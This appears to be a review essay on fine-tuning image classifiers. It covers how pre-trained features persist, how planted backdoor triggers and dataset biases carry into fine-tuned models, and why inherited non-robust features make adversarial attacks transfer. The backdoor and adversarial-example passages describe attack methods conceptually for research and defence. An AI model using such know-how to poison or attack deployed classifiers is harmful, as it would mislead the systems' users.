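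Studies of image networks also found that fine-tuning generally changes early layers less than later ones. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compared four pre-trained networks with versions fine-tuned to recognise Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment on brain scans. The similarity between the original and fine-tuned features generally fell with depth, though where the fall began depended on the pre-training method and the diagnosis. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) studied a version of CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, that processes images with a 12-block Vision Transformer. Xia measured how widely each block spreads its attention over the picture. Even at the highest learning rate, full fine-tuning changed this measure by less than 2% in the first four blocks, while on pictures of pet breeds it fell by 18.5%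 in the last block. Early layers that barely change are useful to attackers, and some attacks target them directly.

*Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) compared weight matrices before and after full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Each matrix amplifies some directions of its input more than others. The study measured how much the 32 most strongly amplified directions before fine-tuning overlapped with those after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 768 by 768 matrix, two unrelated sets of directions would overlap by about 0.04. In CLIP and two versions of DINO, a family of backbones trained on unlabelled images, the overlap stayed close to 1 after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, including flowers, pets and CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning therefore left the main directions of the pre-trained weights almost unchanged.

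Backbones trained on satellite data changed far more when the team fine-tuned them on satellite tasks, with an average overlap of about 0.54. The most extreme case was CROMA, which had an overlap of about 0.1 after fine-tuning to classify crops from a series of satellite images. The total change in its weights was larger than the original weights. The satellite tasks differed from the photograph tasks in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. But the type of task clearly matters, since DINOv2, a backbone trained on ordinary images, had an overlap of only 0.40 after fine-tuning on crop maps. Its successor DINOv3 had an overlap of 0.91 on the same task. Turkoglu and colleagues consider this consistent with stronger pre-training, though the two models also differ in architecture and training recipe.

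Some of this change may have been unnecessary. Turkoglu and colleagues also tried a method that keeps all the original directions and adjusts only how strongly the network amplifies each one. On three satellite mapping benchmarks it scored an average of 42.3%, compared with 44.5% for full fine-tuning, and on a fourth it did slightly better. But on crop classification its accuracies were only in the low 70s, compared with about 86% for full fine-tuning.

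The size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much a network has forgotten. Turkoglu and colleagues found that random changes of the same size disturbed the main directions much less than fine-tuning did, so fine-tuning tends to affect directions that matter. It also matters which weights change. Xia trained only CLIP's last block at a high learning rate, which changed the backbone's weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate did. The model still kept 83.8% of its original accuracy on another task, compared with 22.3% after full fine-tuning.

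Fine-tuning probably changes the weights less when the source and target data are similar. Ning and Braza fine-tuned a network on pictures of plant leaves and found that the weights changed less after pre-training on plant diseases than after pre-training on birds. This is weak evidence because the network was tiny and its first two blocks were frozen.

### When fine-tuning does erase features

In the linear example, a single input in which the pattern appears without changing the class is enough to remove the old weight. Suppose the developer adds a third target input, (1, 0, 1), with the correct answer −1. The old weights in this direction now cause an error, and the only weights that fit all three inputs are (−1, 3, 0). Salman and colleagues similarly found that full fine-tuning of real networks removed a planted bias if the pattern appeared at random across the target classes.

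An old feature can therefore be useless for the new task in two ways. It may be absent from the target pictures, so training does not push the network to change it. Or it may appear in them without predicting the class, so training pushes the network to reduce its influence. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) studied unneeded features in a diagonal linear network much like the one Anguita and colleagues used. High learning rates made the network forget many of the source features that the new task did not need. At low rates, the network stayed closer to its pre-trained features and still fitted the new task.

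Xia found the same effect of the learning rate in CLIP, a full-sized image model. CLIP can classify pictures without further training by comparing them with captions such as "a photo of a dog", which researchers call zero-shot classification. After full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures of land use, CLIP kept 55.0% of its original zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the lowest learning rate and 3.7% at the highest. Its original accuracy was 61.3%, so at the highest rate it classified only about 2% of the pictures correctly, barely better than the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes.

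LoRA preserved much more. The table compares the settings that did best on each target dataset's validation images. "Kept" is the share of the original CIFAR-100 accuracy that remained.

| Target dataset | Full fine-tuning: target accuracy | Full fine-tuning: kept | LoRA: target accuracy | LoRA: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (land use) | 97.2% | 41.2% | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds) | 88.3% | 21.8% | 89.9% | 97.7% |
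| DTD (textures) | 71.8% | 21.4% | 71.2% | 85.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 94.6% | 7.0% | 80.8% | 67.2% |

On traffic signs, LoRA preserved more of the old features partly because it learned less of the new task, but on pets and textures it matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning on the new task. The study covers one family of models, fine-tuned for six epochs on at most a few thousand pictures.

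These figures may not contradict the stability that Turkoglu and colleagues found in CLIP's weights, even though both studies fine-tuned CLIP on the pets dataset, because the studies measured different things. Zero-shot accuracy depends on the new features still matching the original captions, which act as CLIP's old head. If fine-tuning rotates the features, the captions no longer match them, although a newly trained head might still recover the same information. Xia also compared the features directly, using a similarity score called CKA that ignores rotations and equals 1 when nothing else has changed. After full fine-tuning on traffic signs, the average score was still 0.71, although only 7% of the zero-shot accuracy was left. CKA closely tracked the accuracy losses across runs, with a rank correlation of 0.96 on the first two datasets. The features had therefore changed to some extent,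 but much less than the accuracy figure alone would suggest.

Other research also distinguishes losing a feature from losing access to it. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) proposes a way to separate information that training has deleted from information that has moved or that the current head cannot read. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that outputs adapt quickly while internal representations drift slowly. For a time, a model can therefore appear to have forgotten something that someone could still recover from its internal activity. These experiments covered fine-tuning on a narrower range of the original data, so the results may not carry over to an image classifier that learns new classes.

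Fine-tuning can also damage features without erasing them. Kumar and colleagues (2022), cited by both Billa and Xia, showed that full fine-tuning can distort pre-trained features and reduce accuracy on pictures unlike the target data. Based on the span argument, this may happen because training changes the features mainly for pictures that resemble the target data and leaves them closer to their old values for other pictures, but the same head has to classify both. A fine-tuned classifier that does well on its own test set may then do worse on unfamiliar pictures than one with a frozen backbone.

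Developers can undo some of the loss if they keep the downloaded weights. After full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, Xia averaged the original and fine-tuned weights of CLIP's backbone equally. This raised the share of zero-shot accuracy retained from 43.9% to 90.8%, while accuracy on EuroSAT itself was still 94.5%. However, averaging also moves the network closer to the public weights, which an attacker can download too.

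## Do biases of the original dataset still steer fine-tuned classifiers?

Researchers have found that features learned from the original dataset often change a fine-tuned classifier's predictions, even when none of the fine-tuning images contain the relevant pattern. They have also found that modest changes to the fine-tuning data can correct some inherited biases. Whether a bias persists depends mainly on what the fine-tuning images contain and which weights the developer lets change.

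### A yellow square on the dogs

Salman and colleagues first studied a bias they had planted themselves with a backdoor attack. In this kind of attack, an attacker adds a small fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training pictures and labels all of those pictures as one class. The trained network behaves normally on clean pictures but predicts the attacker's class whenever the trigger appears. Gu and colleagues had already found in 2017 that stop-sign detectors stayed sensitive to a planted trigger after fine-tuning.

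The team used the trigger as a stand-in for a dataset bias. Researchers rarely know every bias in a real dataset, but they know exactly which pictures carry a planted trigger and can train a second network without it for comparison. The team added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, which cover 118 of the 1,000 classes, and left the labels unchanged, so the square became a clue that a picture showed some kind of dog.

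The team trained one ResNet-18 on the altered ImageNet and another on the ordinary version, then adapted both to target datasets without any squares. The paper's target datasets range from 2,040 training pictures of flowers to 75,750 of food. The attack success rate was the share of test pictures classified correctly without the square but incorrectly with it. Even a network that has never seen the square will make some errors, because the square can hide part of the object, so the evidence for bias transfer is the difference in attack success rate between the two networks.

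With a frozen backbone, the attack succeeded more often across the target datasets when the network had been pre-trained on the altered ImageNet. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but did not remove it. The paper charts these rates without stating the values. An appendix repeats the test on CIFAR-10 with several other architectures. The bias again transferred when the backbone was frozen, but after full fine-tuning all of them seemed more resistant to the square than ResNet-18. The evidence that a planted trigger survives full fine-tuning therefore comes mostly from that one small network. Full fine-tuning also used the same training settings as training the head alone. The learning rate strongly affects how much a network forgets, so other settings might have given a larger or smaller effect.

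The new head learns nothing about a feature that no target picture activates, so the square probably affects it through other features. Pre-training probably linked the square to features that dogs also activate, such as those for fur or muzzles. The new head uses some of these features for its own classes, so adding the square changes the scores of those classes.

Salman and colleagues also varied how many dog pictures carried the square. The source network became more sensitive to the square as this number rose, but the adapted networks did not reliably do so. Even a small share of altered pictures was enough for the bias to transfer. The team concludes that the strength of the correlation between trigger and label does not matter. However, every picture with a square showed a dog in all of these tests, so the experiment varied how common the square was, not how reliably it indicated a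 dog. Still, the result means a developer can't dismiss a quirk of the source data just because it is rare.

Finally, the team added squares at random across the target classes. This removed the bias when every layer could change, but some of it remained when the backbone was frozen. If the square and real fur activate the same features, a new head cannot ignore one without also ignoring the other.

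### People with dogs, and age with gender

Real biases are usually less clear-cut than a yellow square. Salman and colleagues tested a more natural one by training networks to tell cats from dogs on images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. In the biased source dataset, people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. A comparison dataset contained no people. They then adapted the networks to new pictures of 485 cats and 485 dogs, again without people.

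Classifiers fine-tuned from the biased source network remained highly sensitive to people, whether or not the backbone was frozen, as the linear example would suggest. The source network trained without any people was also slightly sensitive to them. The team suspects that pictures with people also contain other confusing objects, so comparing the two source networks is again more informative than looking at either result alone.

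The next experiment trained networks to classify faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, as "young" or "old". In the biased source dataset, 4,000 of the 5,000 old faces were men and 4,000 of the 5,000 young faces were women. The comparison dataset had equal numbers of old men, old women, young men and young women. The team then fine-tuned the network trained on each dataset on 10,000 new faces, which were either all women, 80% women or half women. Within each gender, half the faces were old and half young, so gender did not predict age.

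The classifiers from the biased source still tended to judge men as old and women as young. With every mix and both adaptation methods, they were more sensitive to gender than classifiers from the balanced source, though the mix affected which gender they responded to more strongly.

This result is harder to explain than the one for people and dogs. The half-and-half mix plays the same role for gender as the random squares did for the trigger, yet the bias survived full fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a yellow square is separate from the object, while the visible signs of age and gender overlap in a face, for example in the hair and skin. Suppressing the response to gender may therefore also remove information about age. Another possible reason is that the source and target tasks were the same, so the downloaded features already fitted most of the target faces and fine-tuning may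 have changed them little. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Patterns nobody planted

Salman and colleagues had created or exaggerated the bias in their earlier experiments, but for the last one they used ordinary ImageNet. Many pictures in the "tennis ball" class contain a round yellow shape, and pictures in the "chainlink fence" class contain a regular mesh. When they laid either pattern over ImageNet pictures, the predictions of a network trained on ImageNet shifted towards the matching class.

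The team adapted the ImageNet network to CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and trained other networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch. They then laid the patterns over the test pictures. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test pictures in each class, so a classifier that ignores the pattern should predict each class about equally often. The networks trained from scratch came close to this, but the adapted networks' predictions were heavily skewed under both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning. The mesh had a similar effect on classifiers of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow disc had one on classifiers of aircraft, birds and scenes. A hat, which ImageNet networks associate with the class "cowboy hat", also skewed predictions on CIFAR-10.

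This experiment is the most relevant one for most developers because nobody had tampered with its source dataset. But its comparison isolates the bias less well than the one with the yellow square. The adapted networks differ from those trained from scratch in everything they learned from ImageNet, including many features unrelated to tennis balls. A better control would be a network trained on ImageNet without the tennis-ball class. The overlays are also large and artificial, so the skew does not show how many mistakes such biases cause on ordinary photographs.

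### Correcting the bias with new training data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They fine-tuned every layer of a ResNet-50 and tuned the learning rate and weight decay. In most tests, they measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often a classifier reports something that isn't there.

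To check whether bias transfers at all, researchers pre-trained one network to tell men from women, which gave it strong gender features. Three control networks learned to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. The researchers then fine-tuned each network to recognise 11 other attributes in CelebA, with 1,024 faces per task. The gender network ended up more biased than the most biased control for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven.

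The inherited bias was stronger when the attribute was more closely tied to gender in the target data and when it was harder to see than gender. These estimates are uncertain because they come from a regression on only 22 observations. With enough target pictures, the difference between the gender network and the control disappeared. This took about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which had the largest inherited bias.

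Wang and Russakovsky then tried to reduce the bias by changing the target data. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. They raised this share in the training data by substituting new pictures or by giving more weight to some of the existing ones, and left the test data unchanged. The table shows the results for MoCo, a backbone pre-trained on unlabelled pictures, with 1,024 training faces. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random face with the attribute a higher score than a random face without it. A negative gap means more false positives for men.

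| Women's share of training faces with eye bags | New pictures: AUC | New pictures: gap | Reweighting: AUC | Reweighting: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as the test data) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Raising the share to 30% with new pictures cut the gap by about two fifths with no visible loss of accuracy. The method also worked for chairs in COCO, with 5,000 training pictures and a backbone pre-trained on scenes. Raising women's share of the people pictured with chairs from 20% to 40% reduced the gap from −0.024 to −0.002, and the AUC stayed at 0.84. With only 128 faces, the CelebA tasks needed larger changes.

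These gaps combine inherited bias with bias from the target data, which the researchers had deliberately skewed. A smaller gap therefore shows that a developer can reduce the finished classifier's bias, but it doesn't show that the old gender features are gone. The method also requires the developer to have labels for the bias and to know which bias to look for, and someone building a bird classifier is unlikely to think of adding pictures with chain-link fences.

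Wang and Russakovsky studied a second kind of bias, in which pre-training covers only one variety of a class. Light hair, for example, can be blond or brown. Across 12 such pairs, they fine-tuned networks on 128 pictures, with the positive examples split evenly between the two varieties. A network that had seen only one variety in pre-training had an AUC 0.124 lower on the other variety than one pre-trained on it. With 1,024 pictures, the difference shrank to 0.036. In a harder test, the missing variety made up only 10% of the positive fine-tuning examples. Raising this to 30% let the network catch up in six of the 12 pairs with 128 pictures, and in eight with 1,024.

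A few well-chosen fine-tuning pictures can raise accuracy more than a better backbone. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned networks to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection, but took 90% of the 128 training pictures from COCO, which mostly shows richer regions. The right object was among the network's top five answers 8.4% of the time with a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet, and 13.1% of the time with one pre-trained on GeoDE, another geographically diverse collection. Doubling the share of Dollar Street pictures from 10% to 20%, or from about 13 pictures to 26, raised the ImageNet backbone's score to 21.7%.

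More fine-tuning data does not help remove a bias from pre-training if that bias is useful for classifying the new data. Wang and Russakovsky selected the half of COCO in which objects best predicted the gender of the person pictured. They fine-tuned two networks on these pictures, one pre-trained on gender and one control. The difference in bias between the two was larger with 10,000 pictures than with 1,000. The researchers suggest that gender was so useful on these data that the first network benefited from continuing to rely on it.

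*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) traced a bias in a chest X-ray classifier to a single attention head, a component that determines which parts of a picture the network uses. The head focused on annotations in the corners of the X-rays in 123 of about 200 pictures before full fine-tuning, and in 121 of those same pictures afterwards. The annotations still helped to predict the diagnosis in the fine-tuning data, so training never penalised the network for relying on them.

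Pre-training does not always make bias worse. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that fine-tuned classifiers depended slightly less on where things appear in a picture than classifiers trained from scratch. The paper speculates that a network that has learned the typical positions in one dataset may not adapt easily to those in another, and so uses position less.

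### Bias inside the features

A classifier's errors depend on both its backbone and its head. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, examined only the backbone's features. For example, they measured how similar a network's features for pictures of a car alone are to its features for pictures of a car with a man, and did the same for a car with a woman. They ranked such pairs by similarity before and after fine-tuning, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means fine-tuning left the order unchanged, and a correlation near 0 means the new order is almost unrelated to the old one.

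They tested six pre-trained networks, fine-tuning each on COCO, with about 200,000 pictures, and on Open Images, with over 9 million.

| Pre-trained network | Score after COCO | Score after Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT (ResNet-50), full ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR (ResNet-50), no labels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
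| MoCo (ResNet-50), no labels | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Five of the six networks kept more of the old order after fine-tuning on COCO than on Open Images. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that a network is more likely to adopt the biases of the target data when the target dataset is large. This is plausible and fits the CelebA results, but the comparison is weak. The team used 206 hand-picked test pictures for COCO and 1,925 less carefully checked ones for Open Images, so the size of the training set is not the only difference. Only seven of the 12 scores were statistically significant, and judging by the reported p-values, each score is based on only nine or 12 ranked pairs.

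A high score also means only that the order stayed the same, which could happen in an unbiased network too. A separate test measured stereotypes more directly by checking whether pictures of men were closer to cars, and pictures of women closer to fashion accessories, than the other way round. It showed that fine-tuning can add biases as well as remove them. The ImageNet ResNet-50 had no significant association of this kind at first but a clear one after fine-tuning on Open Images, so this bias apparently came from the new data. MoCo initially associated men with surfboards but lost that association after fine-tuning.

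Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, asked whether more biased backbones produce more biased systems. They chose ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias, and connected each to the same language model to answer questions about pictures and write captions. These systems are not classifiers, and the team froze both CLIP and the language model, training only a small connector between them. Across 28 comparisons of bias before and after this training, most correlations were weak, and the strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06.

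Ramos and colleagues explain this by convergence. All ten connectors had to fit the same language model and learned from the same data, so their outputs became more alike. The average similarity between the ten models rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means identical. They conclude that the original bias becomes largely irrelevant after enough adaptation.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The similarity figures are also hard to interpret, because they compare the models' patterns of similarity between pictures and would rise even if the connectors just made all the pictures look more alike. CLIP itself was frozen, so it kept all its old features, and only the connector's output converged.

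Ramos and colleagues also found that a backbone's level of bias depends heavily on the test pictures. Of the 29 CLIP versions they examined, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures of guitars. Watermarked pictures were the only group for which the ranking of the models matched the overall ranking reasonably well. A single bias score for a set of public weights may therefore be a poor predictor of their bias in a particular application.

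### How far the findings conflict

Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. Frozen layers explain part of the disagreement, because random squares in the target data removed the planted bias only under full fine-tuning, where all layers can change. But Salman and colleagues also found inherited biases after full fine-tuning, for people beside dogs and for the chain-link pattern.

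In those two cases, the target data lacked the pattern altogether. Wang and Russakovsky always included both men and women, so training could correct a reliance on gender wherever it caused errors, and the two sets of results are compatible. If the target dataset is large, training may correct such a reliance even with a frozen backbone. Wang and Russakovsky cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who had access to all 130,216 CelebA training faces and found that retraining the last layer helped to overcome this kind of reliance.

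Results for age and gender in CelebA still conflict. Salman and colleagues found bias even after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces, more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky needed to remove it for bags under the eyes. The amount of data therefore cannot explain the difference. The architecture might, since ResNet-18 also retained the yellow-square bias more than other networks did. The source tasks also differed. Salman and colleagues' network had learned to use gender to judge age, while Wang and Russakovsky's had learned to recognise gender but had never used it to predict the target attribute. The measures differed too, since Salman and colleagues compared overall accuracy for men and women, while Wang and Russakovsky compared false positives after adjusting each classifier's decision threshold. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

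The CLIP study is also compatible with bias transfer, because it tested whether differences between backbones carry over. A bias that all ten versions of CLIP shared and passed on equally would produce no differences to correlate. Shared biases matter a great deal when thousands of developers start from the same weights. They are also easy to miss, because a developer's test and training pictures usually come from the same source, so patterns missing from the training pictures are missing from the test pictures too.

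## Why do inherited features make a fine-tuned model easier to attack?

Pre-training can also leave a network with non-robust features, which are much fainter than a yellow disc or a chain-link fence and easy for an attacker to flip. There is good evidence that such features exist and that fine-tuned networks inherit weaknesses from their pre-trained weights. It is less certain how much easier these weaknesses make them to attack than networks trained from scratch, because the main study's figures depend heavily on the attack used.

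### Useful features that are easy to flip

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a single number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the class:

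$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

The feature is also robust if this agreement survives the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker's limit $\Delta$ allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average agreement with the class falls below zero under attack.

A classifier with only two input values shows how this happens. Suppose the first value averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the first value gives the right class 84% of the time. The sign of the second is right 98% of the time, even though its averages are much closer together. The most accurate classifier divides each average by the squared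 standard deviation to get weights of 1 and 40, and is right 98.7% of the time.

A typical input from the positive class, (1, 0.1), scores 1 + 4 = 5. If an attacker lowers both values by 0.15, the input becomes (0.85, −0.05) and the score drops to 0.85 − 2 = −1.15, which changes the predicted class. A classifier that used only the first value would still classify this input correctly, but its accuracy on unaltered inputs would be 84%. Standard training optimizes for that accuracy, so it gives the second value the large weight.

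Ilyas and colleagues analyse the same kind of problem with two bell-shaped classes in any number of dimensions. They show that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's limit on the size of a change is the same in every direction, while the classifier measures a change relative to the normal variation in that direction.

### Training on wrong labels

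To check whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels all looked wrong. They chose a new class for each training picture, changed the picture slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A picture of a dog, for example, might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat" and a faint pattern that the network associates with cats. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

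The new classes were chosen either at random or by a fixed rule, such as assigning every dog to the class "cat". The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
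| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that relies on visible features will get almost everything wrong. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", for example, it will call real dogs cats. The new network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned mostly from the faint patterns. These patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures, or they would not have helped the network classify them.

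In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training data. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples with their correct labels. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until the network's final features for the two pictures matched. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they used an ordinary network's features to make the pictures, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack. The training data therefore contribute to the vulnerability.

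If this account is right, attacks should transfer from one classifier to another. In the example with two values, a classifier trained on a fresh sample of the same data will again have a weight of about 40 on the second value. A change computed to fool one classifier will therefore also fool the other, even though they were trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction by training five architectures on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these pictures were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50. This is a correlation across only five architectures, and a general similarity between some of the networks could also explain it.

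### Features or bugs

Many adversarial examples made on one network fail on another that was trained separately. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255 and tried them on other ImageNet classifiers. A basic ten-step attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of pictures, VGG-16 (another convolutional network) on 36.5%, and a Vision Transformer on 7.5%. An attack with one large step fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of pictures and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The extra steps apparently exploited details specific to the ResNet-50 rather than features it shares with the other networks.

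Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, isolated this second kind of weakness. He trained a target network and ten others on CIFAR-10, then searched for image changes that fooled the target but not the other ten. With changes limited to 8/255, these examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for standard PGD examples. But they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

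A new network trained on Nakkiran's examples also learned nothing useful. When he repeated the wrong-label experiment with PGD examples, the new network classified 23.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. A network trained on his own examples classified 2.5% correctly and gave the class implied by the wrong labels 75.9% of the time.

He also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted almost all 10,000 training pictures, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on almost every test picture. After only one pass through the data, the network was still robust,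 so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that adversarial examples can also arise from bugs. They say they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the problem, so fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks and that a new network learns nothing from them, as their account predicts.

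Other critics questioned the wrong-label experiment. Gabriel Goh showed that when the new classes are random, the attack can also shift visible features slightly towards the new label, so some of the accuracy may come from robust features. Engstrom and colleagues accept this for the random labels, but under the fixed rule the visible features always point to the wrong class, and the small change cannot reverse them. Goh and Nakkiran also criticised the definition of a useful non-robust feature because it includes a robust feature mixed with useless, fragile noise. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition is too loose, but note that a network relying on such mixtures would have failed the fixed-rule test.

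In the comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace suggests instead that the altered pictures simply pass the first network's behaviour on to the second. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works between different architectures, so the second network cannot be copying weights and must be learning the same features. If those features did not generalise, the second network would do badly on new pictures. The two interpretations therefore differ mainly in emphasis.

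Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so a small change along one can disturb many others.

The distinction between features and bugs matters less for fine-tuned models than for separately trained ones. Nakkiran's examples failed on new networks because each network had its own bugs. A fine-tuned network starts with the public weights, so it can inherit their bugs along with their useful features. An attack that transfers from the public weights to a fine-tuned model could therefore be exploiting either.

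### Fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch

In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained three ResNet-18 networks for each of seven datasets: pets, flowers, cars, food, CIFAR-10, NICO and their own Alphabet set of shifted, noisy letters, with 1,000 training images per letter. They trained the first network from scratch, trained only a new head on a frozen ImageNet backbone for the second, and fully fine-tuned the third from the ImageNet weights. They attacked all three with ten steps of PGD at a limit of 0.5. The table shows the percentage accuracy on unaltered ("clean") and attacked test pictures.

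| Target dataset | Scratch: clean | Scratch: attacked | Frozen: clean | Frozen: attacked | Fine-tuned: clean | Fine-tuned: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 | 40.23 | 86.45 | 3.38 | 89.78 | 15.70 |
| NICO | 81.29 | 53.45 | 91.03 | 10.34 | 94.27 | 28.33 |
| Flowers | 61.29 | 55.96 | 87.98 | 8.23 | 91.98 | 27.86 |
| Cars | 74.54 | 53.61 | 41.90 | 0.12 | 81.25 | 18.57 |
| Food | 74.52 | 28.24 | 58.59 | 0.74 | 78.93 | 22.30 |
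| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 | 57.33 | 78.48 | 0.00 | 95.54 | 1.34 |
| Alphabet | 100.00 | 99.92 | 59.60 | 0.00 | 99.94 | 2.90 |

On every dataset, the network trained from scratch was the most accurate under attack, and the network with the frozen backbone was the least accurate. Pre-training did raise accuracy on clean pictures of pets and flowers by about 30 points. On CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, it barely changed clean accuracy but removed nearly all of the accuracy under attack.

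Fully fine-tuned models always did better under attack than models with only the head trained, as one would expect if full fine-tuning overwrites some of the inherited weaknesses. The team tried several learning rates and reported the highest accuracy, so choosing the rate for resistance to attack might give a different result.

### Tracing the weakness to ImageNet

Lower accuracy under attack could have had a cause other than ImageNet. To test this, Zhang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on the ImageNet network before fine-tuning and added it to the target pictures. It clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but barely affected the networks trained from scratch. Both kinds of network had the same architecture and target data, so the main difference was whether training had started from the ImageNet weights.

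This result is the study's strongest evidence that the weakness is inherited. The team computed the perturbation without using any of the fine-tuned networks, so it does not depend on the target task. A stricter test would also have tried a universal perturbation from an unrelated network, to check whether the fine-tuned networks are sensitive to any pattern of this kind. The paper charts the losses but does not give the numbers.

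A test on the letters also supports this. Zhang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on the finished fine-tuned network and applied it to versions of that network saved earlier in training. It already worked very well at the start of fine-tuning, when the network had learned little from the letters. The perturbation for the fine-tuned network looked like noise, but the network classified it as an "A" with 100% confidence when shown it alone. The perturbation for the network trained from scratch contained visible letter edges.

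The team also used canonical correlation analysis to measure how similar the networks' features were. This method pairs directions in two networks' activity that vary together over the same pictures, then averages the correlations. On most datasets, the fine-tuned network was more similar to the ImageNet network than to the one trained from scratch on the target data. This suggests that fine-tuning keeps many old features, but it does not show which of them are fragile. The study also does not compare two networks trained from scratch with different random starting weights, which would not match perfectly either.

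Fine-tuned networks tended to lose more of their accuracy under attack when the target pictures were less like ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets of pictures by comparing the ImageNet network's features for each. Above a distance of 1.0, the attack removed almost all of the accuracy. With only seven datasets, other differences could explain the pattern. For example, the networks that lost the most were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, which are also the two datasets on which networks trained from scratch reached the highest clean accuracy.

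One possible reason is that ImageNet features distinguish letters poorly, so the classifier has to rely on small differences between them. The team measured steepness, or how much the features change relative to the largest change in any pixel. On the letters, the ImageNet features had an average steepness of 367.4, compared with 32.9 for features trained on the letters. But this measure also rises if a network's feature values are larger. Engstrom and colleagues avoid this problem in their measure of robustness by dividing the change by the usual distance between two pictures' features. The steepness figures lack that correction, so the elevenfold difference is hard to interpret.

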